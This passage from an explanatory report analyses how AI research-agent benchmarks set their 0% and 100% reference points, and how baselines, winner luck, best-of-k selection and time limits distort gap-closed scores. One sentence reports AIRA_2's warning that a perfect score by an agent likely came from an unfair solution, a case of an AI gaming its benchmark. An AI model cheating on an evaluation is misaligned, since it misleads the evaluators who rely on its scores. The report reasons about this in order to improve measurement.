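A score of 50% can describe very different achievements, because each benchmark has its own definition of 0% and 100%. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) usually gives a strong reference solution a score of 0.5, and *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses no human result. The table compares these two with the benchmarks from the earlier sections. A dash means there is no figure.

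| Benchmark | What 0 stands for | What 1 (100%) stands for | Time people had | Time the agent has | Attempts that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLRC-Bench | Organizers' starter code | Winning entry | Length of the competition | 5 hours (10 for rainfall) | Best of 8 |
| RE-Bench | Working starting solution | Expert's reference solution | Up to 32 hours (timed experts) | Up to 32 hours in total | Usually the best within the time budget |
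| MLE-bench | No medal | Any medal | Weeks or months | 24 hours | Average of single attempts |
| MLGym | – | Best agent compared | – | 50 steps | Best of 4 |
| ResearchGym | Raw score of zero | Published result | A research project | 12 hours and $10 | Best and average of 3 |
| AIRS-Bench | Worst valid result of any agent | Published record | A research project | 24 hours | Average of at least 10 |
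| NanoGPT speedrun | Tuned starting script | Human record | Open-ended contest | 0.6 to 8.7 days | Usually the best of 3 or more |
| AutoResearchExam | Trivial baseline | Perfect score, or a limit that no score reaches | – | 24 hours | One run with unlimited submissions |
| FML-bench | Unchanged baseline | A gain as large as the metric's whole range | – | 100 steps | Average of 3 |

Only RE-Bench gives people and agents the same number of hours, and even there the 100% mark is a separate solution.

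References also become outdated. According to *AI Research Preference Models*, AIRS-Bench uses the latest public records from when it was published. A fixed record lets us compare agents from different years, but it gradually stops representing the best human work. The speedrun's record keeps improving, so the same program can score lower a few months later.

### How much each reference matters

Calculus shows how strongly gap closed depends on each of its three inputs. For an agent score s, a baseline b and an upper reference h:

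G = (s − b) / (h − b)

Change in G per unit of s = 1 / (h − b)

Change in G per unit of b = −(h − s) / (h − b)²

Change in G per unit of h = −(s − b) / (h − b)²

In the invented image-labeling task, the baseline was 60, the agent 65 and the best human 80, so G was 25%. The table shows how G changes when one of these scores rises by a point. The formulas are exact only for very small changes in the references, but they are good approximations here.

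| Change | Formula (percentage points) | Exact change (percentage points) | New gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scores 66 | +5.0 | +5.0 | 30.0% |
| Baseline scores 61 | −3.75 | −3.9 | 21.1% |
| Best human scores 81 | −1.25 | −1.2 | 23.8% |

Here, a small change in the baseline affects the agent's gap-closure score three times as much as an equal change in the human score, because the agent is three times as far from the human score as from the baseline. In general, the baseline matters more for agents that have closed less than half of the gap, and the human score matters more for agents that have closed more than half. This is why changing the speedrun's baseline by 40 steps hardly affected Claude Fable 5 but removed most of Kimi K2.7's score.

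When the score is below 0 or above 100%, one of the effects changes direction. If the agent has beaten the human, a higher baseline makes its lead look larger. For example, at 90% accuracy, the hypothetical agent has closed 150% of the gap from a baseline of 60%, but 200% from a baseline of 70%. If the agent has fallen below the baseline, a higher human score makes its shortfall look smaller.

The formulas also assume that the agent ends up with the same program whatever the baseline. An agent that edits the starter code might instead add the same five points to any baseline. Starting from 70, it would reach 75 and close 50% of the gap rather than 25%. Gains usually get harder as the code improves, so the actual result is probably between these two cases.

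A narrow gap magnifies random errors because the formulas divide by its width. If the three scores have independent errors with standard deviations σs, σb and σh, the standard deviation of G is approximately

√(σs² + (1 − G)² σb² + G² σh²) / (h − b)

Suppose each score has an error of half a point and G is 25%. With a gap of 20 points, the error in G is about 3 percentage points. With a gap of two points, it is about 32 percentage points, and sometimes much more, because the measured gap can be close to zero.

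On MLRC-Bench's unlearning task, the baseline and the top human solution differ by only 0.0376 in raw score. If the baseline's true score were 0.002 higher than measured, Gemini's gap closure would fall from 5.6% to about 0.3%, well below the 5% that counts as success.

### A winner is an extreme value

The best score in a competition tends to rise with the number of entrants, even if the typical entrant is no better. Suppose the entries' scores are normally distributed, the baseline equals their mean, and the agent scores one standard deviation above it. The agent then beats about 84% of entrants in a competition of any size. But the share of the gap it closes is one divided by the number of standard deviations between the winner and the mean, so that share tends to shrink as more people enter.

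The expected distance for the best of n entries is

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other entries score below x. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for any rank. For a quick calculation, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a close approximation:

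E(n) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

| Entrants | Winner's expected distance from the mean (standard deviations) | Gap closed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 100 | 2.50 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 26% |

The same agent therefore scores less than half as high in a competition with 10,000 entrants as in one with ten. Setting the reference at a fixed percentile avoids this. In any large competition, the entry that beats 90% of the field is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent would close about 78% of the gap to it.

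The winning score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 when there are 100 entrants. A winner who scores that much higher than expected lowers the agent's figure from 40% to 34%, and one who scores that much lower raises it to 48%.

Real leaderboards depart from these assumptions in several ways:

- The baseline is rarely the average entry. If it is one standard deviation below the mean, the agent closes 57% of the gap to the best of 100 and 47% of the gap to the best of 1,000.
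- Entrants share public code and pretrained models, so 1,000 similar entries contain less variety than 1,000 independent ones, and the winner is closer to the rest.
- Many metrics have a ceiling. In the cactus competition, 150 teams had a perfect score, so more entrants could not have raised the top score.
- A few teams may find a much better method or a leak in the data, which puts the winner much further ahead than a normal distribution predicts.

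### The winner's luck

Part of a winner's lead may be luck on the test data. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that predict coin flips. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%.

They also simulate a competition between 1,000 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 3,000 test examples, the best scores 91.7% on average. If the baseline is at 85%, an agent with a true accuracy of 90% closes only about 74% of the gap to the winner, although both have the same true accuracy. With 1,000 test examples, the winner's expected score rises to 92.9% and the agent closes only 63% of the gap.

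The size of this effect varies widely between real competitions. In a Kaggle competition on predicting obesity risk, the top accuracy was 0.912, and Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best classifier's true accuracy was about 0.905. The difference is small, but about a quarter of the entries scored above 0.905. In a melanoma competition, where fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma, the winner's AUC was 0.949, and they estimate that the best classifier's true AUC was 0.899. They warn that this analysis overstates the bias because it treats the entries as independent. In a third competition, on cassava leaf disease, the winner was so far ahead that luck is an unlikely explanation.

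Testing the winning solution on fresh data removes this bias, because luck on the old test set doesn't carry over. Zhang and colleagues do this for MLRC-Bench when they have to create a new test set. When they use the original test set, the winner's luck still inflates the score that counts as 100%, which makes the agents look slightly worse than they are.

### What best-of-k adds

An agent's best score also rises with the number of attempts. If its scores are normally distributed, the best is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the average with three attempts, 1.42 with eight, and 1.77 with 16. Dividing this increase, in score units, by the gap between the baseline and the human reference gives the amount it adds to gap closed.

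Reporting the best attempt therefore favors erratic agents. The table shows two agents on the invented task.

| Agent | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between attempts | Gap closed, average | Gap closed, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 66 | 0.5 | 30% | 34% |
| Erratic | 64 | 4 | 20% | 48% |

The effect can be just as large in practice. *AIRA_2* (Hambardzumyan et al., 2026) also reports its agent's results on AIRS-Bench, on a scale where the published record is 100. On a code retrieval task, the agent averaged 74.8 over three runs, with a best run of 91.1. A weaker agent averaged 23.2 over ten runs, with a best run of 63.0.

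Taking the best run can also select one that cheated. At least one run got a perfect score on a task about ambiguous references, and *AIRA_2* warns that such results usually come from unfair solutions.

Comparing an agent's best attempt with a single winner can be fair, because the winner is also the best of many entries. If each of eight runs were as good as a random human entry, the best of them would close an average of 44% of the gap between the average entry and the best of 1,000, while a single run would average 0%. The chance that one of the eight would beat all 1,000 people is still 8 in 1,008, or 0.8%.

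Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the eight runs represent. If they represent eight separate entrants, the evaluator can test them all and take the best, as a competition does with its teams. If they represent one team, the agent has to choose its final submission without seeing the test scores. The second case is closer to what a user needs, since someone with a new problem has no hidden test scores to choose by. In both cases, eight five-hour trials on MLRC-Bench total 40 hours of work.

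The pass rates of o1-preview on MLE-bench suggest that runs of one model also tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so eight runs are less varied than eight people.

### More time for people, more knowledge for agents

Kaggle contestants often had weeks or months for a problem that MLE-bench agents have to solve in 24 hours. Chan and colleagues tested how much the time limit mattered by giving GPT-4o 100 hours per competition. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won many of its medals in the first few hours, and sometimes lost one later because its scaffold replaced a good solution with a worse one.

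Changing the hardware made even less difference. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the team found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs it inspected. A lack of time or hardware therefore explains little of that agent's shortfall. It may explain more for current agents, which make better use of long runs. On AutoResearchExam, about three quarters of the runs by Muse Spark 1.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 still improved after the twelfth hour.

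Other differences favor the agents, which have newer methods and may have seen the solutions in training. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset after seeing the first few. They also compared agents' code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each competition and found no plagiarism in the submissions that won medals. But this check can't detect an agent that remembers only the winning strategy and writes its own code.

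An experiment by Bespoke Labs suggests that knowing the strategy can help a great deal. The team condensed the lessons from earlier runs into one sentence and gave it to agents as a hint. Over 22 tasks, Claude Opus 5's average score after 200 turns rose from 0.441 to 0.547. Its full research run reached 0.592, so the hint alone produced about 70% of the full run's gain. Muse Spark 1.3 gained less, rising from 0.403 to 0.447, but its full run reached only 0.449. A half-remembered forum post is probably less useful than a hint written for the task, so these gains are closer to an upper limit on the effect of contamination.

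The agents' and people's advantages don't necessarily cancel out. Newer methods help agents most on old competitions, while extra time helps people most on problems that reward long experimentation. The balance therefore differs from task to task, which a benchmark's average doesn't show.

### AutoResearchExam: the leader depends on the time window

AutoResearchExam has 29 open-ended machine learning tasks. An agent can submit as often as it likes during its 24 hours and sees a validation score each time, but never the score on the hidden test data. The benchmark converts each result into a reward:

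Reward = r₀ + (1 − r₀) × u / (1 + u)

Here r₀ is the reward for the baseline, usually 0. For metrics without natural limits, u is how much of the gap between the baseline and the reference solution the agent closes, with negative values set to 0. Matching the reference gives a reward of 0.5, improving on the baseline by twice the gap gives 0.67, and improving on it by three times the gap gives 0.75. The reward therefore rises more slowly as results improve, without a hard cap.

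Where a best possible score exists, as with accuracy, u measures progress on a logarithmic scale of the distance remaining to that score. The invented agent would have a u of 0.19 and a reward of 0.16. A perfect result gets a reward of 1, whereas AIRS-Bench's logarithmic formula would give it an infinite score.

The main metric is the average hidden-test reward over the whole run, weighted by time:

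AUARC = sum of (reward × time for which it was held) / total time

AUARC stands for "area under the AutoResearch curve". An agent that reaches 0.4 after one hour and stays there averages 0.38 over 24 hours. An agent that reaches 0.3 after one hour and 0.6 after 14 hours averages 0.41. If the test had ended after 12 hours, the first agent would have had the higher average, 0.37 to 0.28.

The leading models swapped places in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had the higher reward for about the first three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on average. Fable's time-weighted average took much longer to catch up with Astra's and was narrowly ahead by hour 22. This suggests that Fable's later lead was much smaller than Astra's early one, because Fable needed many hours to offset Astra's advantage from the first three.

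Which model ranks first therefore depends on the length of the test and on whether the score counts only the final result or the whole path to it. A 12-hour test would probably have put Fable first by final result and Astra first by AUARC. RE-Bench's comparison of agents with experts also depended on the time budget.

### FML-bench: dividing by the range of the metric

FML-bench divides an agent's gain by the distance between the best and worst scores that the metric allows:

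Normalized improvement = max(0, (agent score − baseline score) / |best possible − worst possible|)

For metrics where lower is better, the numerator changes sign. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, so the hypothetical agent would score 0.05 and the best human 0.20. Even a perfect program would score only 0.40, because the baseline already gets 60% right.

This formula doesn't divide by the gap between the baseline and the best human, which can be narrow. Raising the invented baseline by one point therefore lowers the agent's score by 0.01, however close the best human score is to the baseline. The disadvantage is that the highest possible score is larger for tasks with a weak baseline, so those tasks have more influence on the mean.

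Three of the 18 tasks use metrics with no worst possible score, so Zou and colleagues use the baseline score instead. The formula then measures the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the agent closes, which usually gives much larger numbers. They caution that the overall mean mixes the two scales. One of the three tasks, on machine unlearning, has scores between 0.79 and 0.97, while most scores on the other tasks are below 0.25.

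The three tasks affect the results considerably. Zou and colleagues compared six research agents that all used GPT-5.4 but searched for solutions differently. The AI Scientist v1, which develops several ideas in parallel, averaged 0.132, and 41% of that came from the unlearning task. Without the three tasks, its mean would be 0.092.

Leaving out the three tasks hardly changes the top of the ranking. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of solutions, averaged 0.193, and Autoresearch, which keeps any change that helps, averaged 0.192. Both would average about 0.16 without those tasks.

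FML-bench also reports how often each agent beats another on the same task, which doesn't depend on the scale. The two leaders are nearly tied on this measure too, at 58.5% and 57.4%. Neither measure compares agents with humans, so an average of 0.193 could be close to what a skilled researcher would achieve on these tasks or far below it.
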